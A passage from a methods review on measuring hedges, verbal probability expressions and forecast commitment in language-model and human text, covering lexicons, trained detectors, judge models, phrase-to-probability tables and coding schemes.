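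Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left "however" and "although" out of their lexicon because these words organize an argument and don't necessarily express doubt. Stevanović's list omits "probably" and puts "likely" in a separate list of forward-looking words, with "will" and "expect". Densities from the two lexicons are therefore not comparable.

### Inflation forecasts by two imaginary economists

Stevanović used this lexicon to study how a model's assumed background affects its forecasts. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o received US economic data up to January, April, July or October 2021. They had to forecast inflation for each month of that year and explain their reasoning. In some prompts the model played an economist who had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the inflation of that decade; in others, one who had started in the mid-2000s and had known only low inflation. Five runs for each combination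 of model, persona and date produced 79 explanations (one run gave none).

For each explanation, Stevanović calculated net uncertainty:

$$U = \frac{G - C}{W} \times 1000$$

G is the number of hedging terms, C is the number of certainty terms, such as "clearly" and "no doubt", and W is the number of words. A higher score means more hedging, which is the reverse of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's score.

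The "young" explanations scored about 22 in April and July, while the "experienced" ones stayed at 16 to 17 throughout. The young persona also made worse forecasts. In April it predicted average inflation of 3.63% for 2021, while the experienced persona predicted 5.33%. The true figure was 6.93%. The model may have been less sure when it played the young economist, in which case readers could have used its wording as a warning.

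The lexicon may also explain the difference, because it counts words such as "but" as hedges. By April, prices were already rising faster than someone used to low inflation would expect, and the young persona attributed this to temporary disruptions. That kind of argument uses many sentences like "Inflation has jumped, but the causes are temporary," which is quite firm but still adds a hedge to the score. Recounting without "but", "however", "although" and "if" would show how much of the difference reflects doubt.

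Mentions of the month of May could also have raised the scores, because Stevanović converted all the text to lowercase and the methods appendix gives no rule for telling the month from the verb "may". Since both personas were forecasting the same months, this would affect the overall level more than the gap between them. The prompts specified a single figure rather than a range for each month, so the forecasts themselves don't show whether the young persona was less certain.

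The gap is at least large enough for a reader to notice. At five or six extra hedging terms per thousand words, a typical explanation from Claude, which averaged 970 words, would contain five or six more, and one from ChatGPT, which averaged 395, about two more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's largest effect was much smaller. Retelling a dispute in the third person made the explanations more confident by 0.082 markers per 100 words. Their explanations averaged about 91 words, so the difference was roughly one marker in every 13 explanations. A reader would not notice a change that small, though a study with more than 100,000 explanations can detect it.

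### Detectors trained on labeled sentences

Unlike a word list, a detector trained on sentences in which people have marked the hedges uses the surrounding words, so it can, at least in principle, distinguish the hedge in "the bill appears dead" from the literal verb in "new jobs will appear".

The best-known test of such detectors is the 2010 shared task of the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL-2010). Research teams competed to find hedged sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. In a second task, they had to mark each hedge's scope, the part of the sentence it weakens. In "The law may pass in 2028, and the new agency will open in 2029", the scope of "may" ends at the comma. Hedge density treats the whole sentence as hedged, although the second prediction is firm. Scope is harder to find than the hedge because the detector has to identify both where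 the passage starts and where it ends.

Bakhshi's (2026) review, *Saying More Than They Know*, describes hedge words as precise markers of uncertainty whose detection depends heavily on the domain. One reason is that the same word can be used differently in different fields. "Suggest" usually softens a conclusion in a biology paper, as in "these results suggest", but in a policy forecast, "analysts suggest a new tax" reports a proposal. Biology papers also rarely use "may" to mean permission, whereas a forecast about AI law might say that "companies may apply for a license from 2028". A detector trained on biology papers will probably label that "may" a hedge.

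Forecasts also contain expressions that are rare in the training texts, such as odds, ranges and named scenarios. A detector's published scores measure how well it works on the texts its developers chose, so anyone using an existing detector should label a few hundred sentences from their own forecasts and measure precision and recall on those.

### Extraction by a judge model

A judge model, a language model used to score text, needs no training examples. The researcher gives it a definition and asks it to copy out every expression of uncertainty and label each with its sentence number and type, such as hedge, booster, probability, condition or attributed opinion. A program then checks that each copied phrase occurs in the text, which catches invented quotations. A judge model can find expressions that no word list would include, such as the pair of opposing opinions in sentence 3.

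A model used as a judge can also make mistakes that a word list would not. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva let some models answer the Reddit disputes freely, without asking for a verdict, and used GPT-4.1-mini to classify who each answer blamed. On a sample of 59 answers, two people agreed with each other 68% of the time, but the judge agreed with one of them only 48% of the time and with the other 56%. It put 40% of the answers in the "no verdict" category, compared with 15% to 19% for the people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think it misclassified hedged judgments and advice as refusals to judge. A judge that made the same mistake with forecasts would classify cautious predictions as no prediction. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, and a current one may do better.

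In the same study, another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better on an easier task, finding places where a model checked or reconsidered its conclusion while reasoning. It agreed with human labels 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Neither agreement nor kappa can replace precision and recall. Suppose 60 of 1,000 sentences contain a hedge, and a judge finds 30 of them with no false alarms. It agrees with the human labels on 97% of the sentences, because most sentences have no hedge and the judge labels all of those correctly. Kappa is 0.65, which also looks acceptable. But recall is only 50%, so the judge's estimate of hedge density will be half the true value. This error does little harm to a comparison of two sets of texts if recall is similar for both, but it matters a great deal if recall is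 higher for one model's style than for another's. Researchers should therefore estimate recall separately for each model.

### Automated audits for unhedged answers

The methods so far measure how often a text hedges. An auditor may also want to know on which topics a model stops hedging, and there are too many possible topics to test them all. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to search for such patterns in another. In its hedging task, Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed topics on which GPT-4o-mini might answer without using any word from a list of hedges. Gemini then asked GPT-4o-mini questions on each topic in batches of 20 and tested the results.

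Each test compares the share of unhedged answers with a baseline. If the baseline is one third and 12 of 20 answers about chip production contain no hedge, the chance of getting at least 12 at the baseline rate is 1.3%. That seems convincing if chip production is the only topic tested. But an auditor who tests 30 topics at a 5% threshold should expect one or two to appear significant by chance, even if the model hedges at the same rate on all of them.

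Madras and colleagues' method, called DISCO, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real. It converts each batch's p-value (the 1.3% above) into a score, called an e-value, and multiplies the scores from successive batches on the same topic:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

Here κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the auditor fixes in advance (it is unrelated to the kappa that measures agreement). If κ is 0.5, the chip-production batch scores 4.4, two such batches score 19 and three score 85. The required score depends on how many topics the auditor tried and how many would pass. In the basic version of the procedure, an auditor who tries 20 topics, reports 10 and wants at most 10% of them to be false needs each to score at least 20/(10 × 0.1) = 20, so two batches would fall just short.

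Madras and colleagues retested every reported pattern with 100 new questions. DISCO reported an average of 12.0 patterns per run, of which 11.7 held up. When they instead asked GPT-4o-mini to describe its own habits, they got 7.5 patterns per run, of which only 0.85 held up. A model's account of when it hedges is therefore poor evidence, at least for this older model.

An auditor could use the same method on forecasts, for example to check whether a model hedges about elections but not about chips. The second round of questions guards against chance results, but it can't correct a bad lexicon. If the lexicon contains "but", topics that call for contrasts will look hedged every time. The auditor should also keep the answers the same length, because the audit records only whether each one contains a hedge, and longer answers are more likely to contain one.

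### Real doubt and the appearance of doubt

Even a perfect count of hedges doesn't show whether a model wrote "may" because it was unsure or out of habit. Bakhshi tries to separate the two by sorting markers into "genuine" and "performed". Genuine markers, such as "may", "probably", "if" conditions and "judging by the biopsy results", tie a claim to evidence or indicate how likely it is. Performed markers sound thoughtful without giving any source of doubt. Bakhshi's examples include calling a question "deeply nuanced" and saying that something is true "from a certain perspective".

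Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model labeled the markers. Performed markers were about twice as common in the model-written essays as in either human group. Bakhshi also calculated a genuine-to-performed ratio from the number of genuine markers per sentence (g) and performed markers per sentence (p):

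$$\text{ratio} = \frac{g}{p + 1}$$

The 1 prevents division by zero, but it distorts the result. The last column below leaves it out, using the group averages:

| Writers | Genuine markers per sentence | Performed markers per sentence | Bakhshi's ratio | Genuine markers per performed marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.267 | 5.0 |
| Other human writers | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.172 | 3.1 |
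| Language models | 0.242 | 0.114 | 0.217 | 2.1 |

Genuine markers are more common than performed ones in all three groups, although Bakhshi interprets a ratio below 1 as meaning the opposite. A ratio above 1 would require more than one genuine marker per sentence. The added 1 also changes the ranking, since the language models come last by the simple ratio but between the two human groups by Bakhshi's. The simple ratio supports Bakhshi's main claim better than the published one.

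The prompt may explain part of the difference, because it instructed the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human authors had no such instructions. Bakhshi suggests that this probably reduced the performed markers. It could equally have increased them, since a model instructed to discuss uncertainty may do so even when it has nothing specific to say. Bakhshi also did not formally check the labels against human coders.

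A larger problem is that it may be impossible to make this distinction from the text alone. Sentence 1 of the example, "AI systems could possibly transform many industries by 2030", contains two words on Bakhshi's list of genuine markers, "could" and "possibly", but it cites no evidence and nothing could prove it wrong. Conversely, a model may call a question "deeply nuanced" because it does not know the answer. The labels therefore don't measure sincerity, but they do separate doubt given with a reason or a degree from doubt given with neither. That difference is worth measuring because "the law may fail if the Senate changes hands" is more useful to a reader than "the politics are complex".

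A better set of labels would not solve this. Suppose two models both write "Congress may pass the law." When asked again 50 times, the first predicts almost every time that the law will pass, while the second does so only half the time. The hedge fits the second model's uncertainty but misrepresents the first model's near-certainty. Any method that uses only the sentence has to give both the same label. This includes close reading by an expert, which is how Bakhshi proposes to study the underlying states.

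People can agree on such labels even when the labels are wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people decide whether a model's reconsideration was strong or only "surface hedging", and the two agreed 89.5% of the time. Their agreement shows that they recognized the same style, but not that the model was certain when it wrote that way.

The earlier test with three levels of AI revenue also works for single expressions. If a model's forecasts describe the question as "deeply nuanced" at all three levels, the phrase is a habit, and a researcher could drop it from the lexicon. If "may" appears mostly at the uncertain middle level, it is worth keeping, though many individual uses could still be habit.

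## Turning uncertain wording into probabilities

"It is almost certain that Congress will pass the law" and "It is unlikely that Congress will pass the law" each contain one epistemic marker, so counting markers gives them the same score even though they predict opposite outcomes. To capture that difference, a researcher has to convert each expression into a probability.

In March 1951, the CIA published an estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". According to Collins in *Words of estimative probability*, Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office responsible, took the phrase to mean about 65%, while his colleagues gave figures from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent argued that analysts should use a few expressions with agreed meanings. The attempt to attach numbers to these expressions did not succeed at the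 CIA, but most later work starts from it.

The table gives Kent's scale, as Caplan quotes it in *Converting Ordinary Language to Probabilities*, beside the median answers from an online survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019). The survey asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, what number each phrase suggested. The medians come from Sileo and Moens (2022), *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*. A dash means that the phrase is missing from Kent's five main terms or from Sileo and Moens's list.

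| Phrase | Kent's scale (%) | Survey median and spread (%) |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93 ± 6 | 95 ± 10.9 |
| probable | 75 ± 12 | 70 ± 14.7 |
| likely | – | 70 ± 11.3 |
| about even | 50 ± 10 | 50 ± 4.9 |
| probably not | 30 ± 10 | 25 ± 14.4 |
| unlikely | – | 20 ± 15.0 |
| improbable | – | 10 ± 17.5 |
| almost certainly not | 7 ± 5 | – |

Kent's "±" figures give the range of probabilities an analyst may use a phrase for, while the survey's show how much people's answers varied. The survey's medians are close to Kent's numbers, but people disagreed most about the negative phrases. Nobody can answer below 0%, so a spread of 17.5 around a median of 10 means that some people put "improbable" far above 10%. Kent's ranges also leave gaps, so an analyst who thought an event had a 15% chance had no phrase for it.

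Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes another CIA survey, which found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. Wark put "may" and "could", which both appear in the example forecast, among the expressions that convey probability less directly. Usage also differs between professions. In a declassified CIA text, Kent complained that photo interpreters said "possible" where other analysts would say "probable".

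### A fixed table

The simplest method is to look up each phrase in a table like this one. The researcher first decides which event the phrase applies to. The program then searches for longer phrases before shorter ones, so that it doesn't read "highly unlikely" as "unlikely", and takes the median from the table. If the sentence is about the event not happening, the program subtracts the result from 100%. For example, "It is unlikely that the law will fail" gives a 20% chance of failure and an 80% chance of passing. Explicit probabilities stay as they are. A phrase missing from the table should get no number, because the number for a similar phrase may be quite different.

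Subtracting from 100 can give a different probability from a positive phrasing that seems to mean much the same thing. "The law is likely to pass" gives 70%, not 80%. The same mismatch appears in the averages that Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) use in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. These come from an older synthesis of 20 studies, in which people's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100. Two models that make the same forecast will therefore get different probabilities if one uses mostly negative phrasing and the other mostly positive.

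The probability assigned to a word also depends on the table used. A reader's comment at Econlib (2015) quotes the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), on which "likely" means 66% to 100%. The midpoint of that range is 83%, well above the survey's 70%. But the midpoint is a rather arbitrary summary, because the range also includes everything the IPCC calls "very likely" (90% to 100%).

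Disagreement among human readers limits how well any table can match them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker believes, for example, that it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and asked for the speaker's probability in steps of five points. Across 14 phrases, one person's answer matched another's only 17.6% of the time, and a table of the most common answers would have matched 27.6% of the time. But a person's average for a phrase was typically only about nine points from the group's. That is close enough to compare large sets of forecasts, though a difference of five points between two sentences means very little.

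### A distribution for each phrase

A table hides this disagreement by giving each phrase a single number. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, instead give each phrase a probability distribution, which covers the range of numbers that people take it to mean. They use Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Given the mean μ and standard deviation σ of people's answers, the parameters are:

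$$\alpha = \mu\left(\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2}-1\right) \qquad \beta = (1-\mu)\left(\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2}-1\right)$$

For "likely", a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.113 give a beta distribution with α = 10.8 and β = 4.6. About two thirds of this distribution lies between 59% and 81%. Using the median as the mean is tolerable here but works badly for "improbable", where a few very high answers pull the mean up. Researchers should therefore fit the curves to the individual answers. Wang and colleagues fitted one set of curves to the student survey and another to the answers of 142 radiologists.

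Each forecast can then count partly towards several probability bands, which avoids treating every "maybe" as exactly 50%. Wang and colleagues, for example, represent "maybe" with a beta distribution in which α and β both equal 2. This puts about 30% of the forecast in the 40–60% band, 25% in each adjacent band, and 10% in each of the outermost bands.

The spread also affects the Brier score. If a program draws a reading p at random from the phrase's curve and scores it against the outcome o, the expected score is:

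$$E\left[(p-o)^2\right] = (\mu-o)^2+\sigma^2$$

A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who says "maybe" scores 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, where the extra 0.05 is a penalty for vagueness. The penalty is fair if the study is about what individual readers learn, because each reader has to act on one interpretation. If the study is about the average message, scoring only the mean interpretation makes more sense. Wang and colleagues do both in different parts of their paper.

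The curves are fitted to match the average and spread of the survey responses, so that match is not evidence that they describe other readers. If photo interpreters and analysts use "possible" differently, no single curve will suit both. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o generate its own list of phrases with a curve for each. Curves from readers are the right choice for measuring what a forecast conveys, but a model's own curves may be better for estimating the probability its wording was meant to express.

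Both methods need a program that links each phrase to the right event. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to do this for medical reports, where one sentence may call pneumonia "likely" and edema "possible". It was right for 97% of the items in X-ray reports and 91% in the more detailed CT reports, and long scenarios are probably harder still.

### Judge models and trained scorers

A judge model can score wording that isn't in any table. With Yona and colleagues' prompt, the judge extracts each claim and scores its decisiveness. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) reprint the prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* In its examples, a claim with "I think" gets 0.8, and when an answer names two possible episodes of a television series, each gets 0.5.

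Tao and colleagues tested this prompt against human ratings. They had four language models write answers to trivia questions at five levels of confidence, then paid people to rate 10,000 of the answers from 0 to 100. They also trained a small model to predict the ratings. The final test set had 1,622 answers:

| Method | Mean squared error | Square root, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues' prompt, GPT-5 | 278 | 16.7 |
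| Short prompt about the sentence's tone, GPT-5 | 183 | 13.5 |
| Small scorer trained on the intended confidence levels | 85 | 9.2 |
| Small scorer trained on human ratings | 51 | 7.1 |

The trained scorer also takes very little compute, finishing in about a second a job that took GPT-5 more than ten minutes. But the comparison with GPT-5 makes the scorer look better than it is. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average of the most careful raters, which left about a quarter of the original 50,000. Real readers disagree much more than this test set suggests. The scorer was also trained on ratings filtered the same way, while GPT-5 had to infer the raters' scale.

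Yona and colleagues' prompt also scores refusals differently from Tao and colleagues' raters. The prompt gives an answer like "I don't know" a score of 1.0, because it makes no claim that could be doubtful, while the raters were told to give it 0. The test set has only 11 such answers, but if their scores went into the comparison unchanged, each produced a squared error of 10,000, and together they account for nearly 70 of the 278 points. The prompt would still do much worse than the trained scorer without them, but anyone scoring forecasts should set refusals aside before computing an average.

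*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) trained a scorer on longer and more varied texts, including arguments, newspaper comments and scientific writing. Human coders rated 800 texts for assertiveness, meaning how forceful and definite the language is. The best version of GPT-4o trained on these ratings had less than half the error of earlier methods on new texts from the same sources. Its error was larger on kinds of text absent from its training data, which would include forecasts.

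They then asked 467 people to rate explanations that GPT models had written in less assertive, ordinary and more assertive versions. The scorer's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.59 overall but only 0.05 among the less assertive versions. Correlations usually fall within groups of similar texts, but they were still 0.40 among the ordinary versions and 0.37 among the more assertive ones. The scorer can distinguish tentative texts from assertive ones, but there is little reason to trust its ranking of two tentative texts. This is a serious limitation because many forecasts are tentative.

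Assertiveness also differs from probability. "Congress will certainly reject the law" and "Congress will certainly pass the law" are equally assertive, so a scorer of tone should give them the same score, even though they imply very different probabilities that the law passes. To get that probability, a judge has to know which event to score.

### How models read the same words

A judge model that interprets uncertainty words differently from people will bias every score. Most models interpret these words well in isolation. Seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested matched the answers of a group of people better than a typical individual did. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions describes. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and placed "impossible", "even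 chance" and "certain" almost exactly at 0%, 50% and 100%.

Between these fixed points, models assigned higher probabilities than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Some of the difference may be due to the age of the human figures, which come from studies conducted well before current models existed. If the gap is real, a person who reads "side effects are unlikely" will infer a lower risk than the model would assign to the same words.

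The number a model assigns to an uncertain phrase can also depend on whether the statement is true. Belem and colleagues used statements that the models could check against their own knowledge, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru". They still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should not have mattered. Yet six of the better models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

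A model judge that assigns a licensing law no chance of passing may therefore give "it is possible that Congress will pass the law" a low score because of that estimate, not the wording. The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Researchers can easily check for this error by replacing the event with a neutral placeholder, as in "it is possible that X will happen", and seeing whether the score changes. However, this also removes context that people use to interpret these words, as in the earlier example of deafness and insomnia.

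Language is another kind of context. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), since published in *npj Complexity*, compared readings of uncertainty words in English and Chinese. The USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* summarizes the result as a frequent mismatch between people and AI systems. Belem and colleagues object to comparing American readers with GPT-4 prompted in Chinese, because "probable" may not mean the same in the two languages. A gap between the two could therefore reflect a difference between languages rather than between people and models.

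In Petridis and colleagues' tests, asking the judge model to explain its number usually made its answers more consistent but no closer to people's. It also led to some strange errors, such as GPT-5.4 nano once giving "impossible" a probability of 90% and another small model estimating how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt. An easy way to catch such errors is to include "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" among the items to score.

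### Three sentences from the example

Sentence 5 of the example forecast needs no conversion. Its probability is 0.30 if the scorer takes the claim to be that the law will pass.

According to sentence 2, a company is "likely" to report more than $200 billion in AI revenue. The survey's table assigns "likely" a probability of 0.70, and the curve for the word has the same mean, with a standard deviation of 0.113. If no company reaches the figure, the Brier score is 0.49 with the survey's number, 0.50 with the curve and 0.69 with the midpoint of the IPCC's range. The choice of table therefore affects the score here much more than using a curve instead of a single number.

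Sentence 1 says that AI systems "could possibly" transform many industries. Neither "could" nor "possibly" is among the 19 phrases that Sileo and Moens list, and the closest equivalents elsewhere have very different numbers:

| Wording | Source of the number | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "possible" | Average of people in 20 earlier studies | 37% |
| "possible" | Average of Petridis and colleagues' 19 models | 51% |
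| "maybe" | Mean of Wang and colleagues' example curve | 50% |
| "it's possible" | Tao and colleagues' training label | 50% |
| "possibly" | Tao and colleagues' training label | 25% |

Petridis and colleagues note that people's answers for "possible" form two groups, one near zero and one near 50%. Some people seem to take the word to mean "not ruled out" and others "it could go either way". The 37% average falls between the two groups, so it doesn't describe a typical reader.

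Combined hedges such as "could possibly" are harder to convert. If the phrase means the same as "possibly", the number might stay at 37%. If each word weakens the claim separately, one might multiply 0.37 by 0.37 and get 14%. The wording doesn't show which reading is right, so a researcher should record that the sentence has no stable probability, or give a range as wide as 0 to 0.5, and report how many sentences were like this. Entering 0.5 would treat an indefinite statement as a forecast of even odds.

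### From a number back to words

Models may also need to put a probability into words. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 from answering 50 every time.

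A small vocabulary makes some error unavoidable. If a model uses n evenly spaced numbers, each covers an interval 100/n points wide, and the average distance to the middle of the interval is a quarter of that, or 25/n. GPT-5.5 used 15 different numbers, so its vocabulary could account for about 1.7 points of its error. The rest came from the model using words inconsistently.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a more realistic task. Each model received 100 probabilities from a simulated forecasting system, clustered around a value between 5% and 95%, and had to choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The score measured whether models used phrases that express greater likelihood for higher probabilities, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and its phrases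 were within 8 points of published scales on average. Most of the others were small open models and did much worse.

All nine models tended to choose phrases that overstated the probability, although GPT-5.4's bias was only about one point. Petridis and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite, since a model that assigns "likely" a higher number than people do should use it only for higher probabilities. The two studies used different models and human scales, so it's hard to say which pattern would appear in ordinary forecasts.

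### Certainty about a probability

The same models also rated how certain each simulated forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", which is separate from the probability it gave. One model might give the licensing law a 30% chance after studying a hundred similar bills, while another might give 30% as a rough guess, with 10% or 60% also plausible. Both forecasts mean the law will probably fail, but the second should change more readily when news arrives.

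GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this task, and no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models the exact center and tightness of each cluster did not help, so arithmetic was apparently not the problem. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" instead of the stronger phrases.

However, the test may be too harsh. Under the formula Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used to generate the clusters, even the loosest had a standard deviation of at most about seven points, and the tightest had less than two. Calling all of them "somewhat certain" is defensible, but to get full marks a model had to call some of them "completely uncertain". When the researchers instead measured certainty by each cluster's variance, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. These results are better evidence that models use few words for this kind of certainty than that they can't recognize it.

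English uses many of the same words for a speaker's confidence and an event's probability, so the two are easy to confuse. Belem and colleagues cite research in which people took "I am almost certain" to be about the speaker's knowledge and "it is almost certain" to be about the event. Suppose a model writes, "I am almost certain that the chance of the law passing is about 30%." If only the phrase "almost certain" is looked up in a table of probabilities, the forecast will be recorded as 95% instead of 30%. If the law fails, the Brier score will then be 0.90 instead of 0.09.

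The remedy is to record the probability of the event and the certainty about that probability in separate columns, and to leave the second one empty when the text doesn't mention it, as in sentence 5. A researcher who needs to know the certainty can ask the model for a range as well as a single figure. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) proposes prompts for this, based on a theory in which a belief can be a set of probabilities. If the single figure is 30%, a range of "between 10% and 60%" would show that it is the rough guess rather than the studied estimate.

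## Measuring how far a text commits to a prediction

"Commitment" can be confusing because it has two senses. In linguistics, it means how strongly a speaker presents a claim as true, while in forecasting it means whether the claim can turn out wrong. "AI will certainly change everything" shows strong commitment in the linguistic sense and converts easily into a high probability, but it lacks commitment in the forecasting sense because no event could count against it.

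### How strongly the writer presents a claim

FactBank is a collection of 208 news documents in which coders labeled 8,837 events for commitment in the linguistic sense, as Saurí and Pustejovsky describe in *From structure to interpretation*. The labels show whether the writer presents an event as certain (CT), probable (PR) or possible (PS), and whether as happening (+) or not happening (−). "United States may extend its naval quarantine" is PS+, while "Congress probably won't pass the law" would be PR−. The label Uu marks events on which the writer takes no position.

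Coders distinguish probable from possible by adding a clause that says the opposite is probable. "It may not change, but it probably will" makes sense, so "may not" only expresses a possibility. "I think it's not going to change, but it probably will" sounds contradictory, so "I think" expresses a probability.

FactBank also gives an event a separate label for each person or organization with a view on it. For example, one sentence reports a Russian newspaper's claim that Western leaders "pretended everything was OK" in Russia's economy. The event "everything was OK" is labeled CT+ for the leaders, CT− for the newspaper and Uu for the journalist who wrote the sentence. Similarly, in sentence 3 of the example forecast, some experts expect new jobs but the writer takes no position.

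*The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser) uses a scale instead of categories. For each of its 1,200 short passages, at least eight people rated how certain the speaker was that a particular statement was true, from +3 (certain it is true) through 0 (not certain either way) to −3 (certain it is false). *Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) gives the average ratings for some of the passages. In one, the speaker says, "I don't believe that people should be allowed to carry guns" in their vehicles. The statement that people should be allowed to do so averaged −2.64, so readers took "I don't believe" as a firm rejection rather than a lack of opinion. They would presumably rate "I don't believe Congress will pass the law" similarly.

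Neither system suits numerical forecasts. A 50% forecast and "I have no idea" would both get about 0 on the CommitmentBank's scale, although only the forecast can be scored against the outcome. Both systems would also probably rate sentence 6, "AI will help humanity build a brighter future", as the most committed of the six.

A model may also choose the wrong word. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models from 2024 on short stories. In one type of story, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "must" be in the third, but if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. Qwen2.5 72B chose the right word 95% of the time. Llama 3 8B was right 55% of the time, barely better than always giving the same answer, and got both versions of a story right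 only 12% of the time. These two figures imply that it chose the same kind of word for both versions in about 87% of the pairs.

All four model families did better when the answer was "must" than when it was "may". A model with this weakness could sound too sure in its forecasts, because several outcomes are usually possible. In a second test, on "know", "believe" and "doubt", the best model scored 73%, and the models did better on facts than on characters' beliefs. Li and colleagues say they studied the knowledge models encode, but they inferred it from the models' answers without examining internal activations. The larger models did much better on both tests, so current models may rarely make these mistakes.

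### Whether a claim can turn out wrong

The earlier forecast about Gorbachev was testable because it gave an outcome, a time and a probability. Published predictions often lack at least one of these. Good Authority, a political science website, discusses a columnist's prediction that Iran will "probably" get a nuclear bomb. The prediction has no deadline, so the columnist can always say that it hasn't happened yet.

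Metaxas and Leigh (2013), in *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, searched two Australian political talk shows for falsifiable predictions, meaning ones that evidence could prove wrong. They excluded predictions that covered every possible election result. In about 32 hours of television before two elections, they found only 20 that met their standard.

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues agree with Tetlock that a forecast is clear only if it gives a numerical probability. That rule would exclude most ordinary prose, so it is more practical to also accept a phrase such as "likely" if readers broadly agree on what it means.

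### Coding each claim

The coder first has to find the forward-looking claims. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) usefully treats a question such as "Will Bitcoin rise?" as a prediction only if the writer clearly implies an answer. That study kept only the main prediction in each post, but a coder should keep all the predictions in a long forecast.

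Some finance researchers then simply divide forward-looking statements into specific and non-specific ones, as in a prompt from *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (2023). Six separate questions show why a claim falls short:

- **Event:** Does the claim name an outcome that people could recognize?
- **Threshold:** Does it give a cutoff, if the outcome is a matter of degree?
- **Deadline:** Does it say by when?
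- **Probability:** Does it give a number, or wording that converts to one?
- **Condition:** Does it depend on something else happening?
- **Side:** Does the writer favor an outcome or weigh the outcomes, rather than just list them?

A claim counts as committed if it has an event, a deadline, a probability, a side and any necessary threshold, and no condition. The six sentences come out as follows:

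| Sentence | Event | Threshold | Deadline | Probability | Condition | Side | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Industries | vague | missing | 2030 | unclear ("could possibly") | none | yes | no |
| 2. AI revenue | clear | $200 billion | 2028 results | "likely" | none | yes | yes |
| 3. Jobs | vague | missing | missing | missing | none | no | no |
| 4. Progress | vague | missing | missing | unclear ("may") | energy shortage | yes | no |
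| 5. Licensing law | clear | not needed | end of 2028 | 30% | none | yes | yes |
| 6. Brighter future | vague | missing | missing | "will" | careful stewardship | yes | no |

The commitment rate is the share of forward-looking claims that are resolvable and have a probability:

$$C = \frac{\text{resolvable claims with a probability}}{\text{all forward-looking claims}} = \frac{2}{6} = 33\%$$

The result depends on two coding decisions. Sentence 2 counts only if the researcher has defined AI revenue; a stricter coder would reject it and get 1/6, or 17%. Sentence 3 could also count as two claims, one about lost jobs and one about new ones, which would make the rate 2/7, or 29%. Either choice is defensible in each case, but the coder has to make the same choices for every text.

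Researchers should report the number of committed claims alongside the rate. A forecast that makes a single claim, stated precisely, gets 100%, while one with ten precise claims and 30 vague ones gets 25%, even though the second gives people more to check.

The prompt also affects the commitment rate. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) describes a system that generates every forecast with a title, a description and a timeframe, then estimates its probability in a separate step. A high commitment rate for those forecasts would reflect the system's design more than the model's habits. Prompts that ask for ordinary prose are better for measuring those habits.

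### Statements that give both sides

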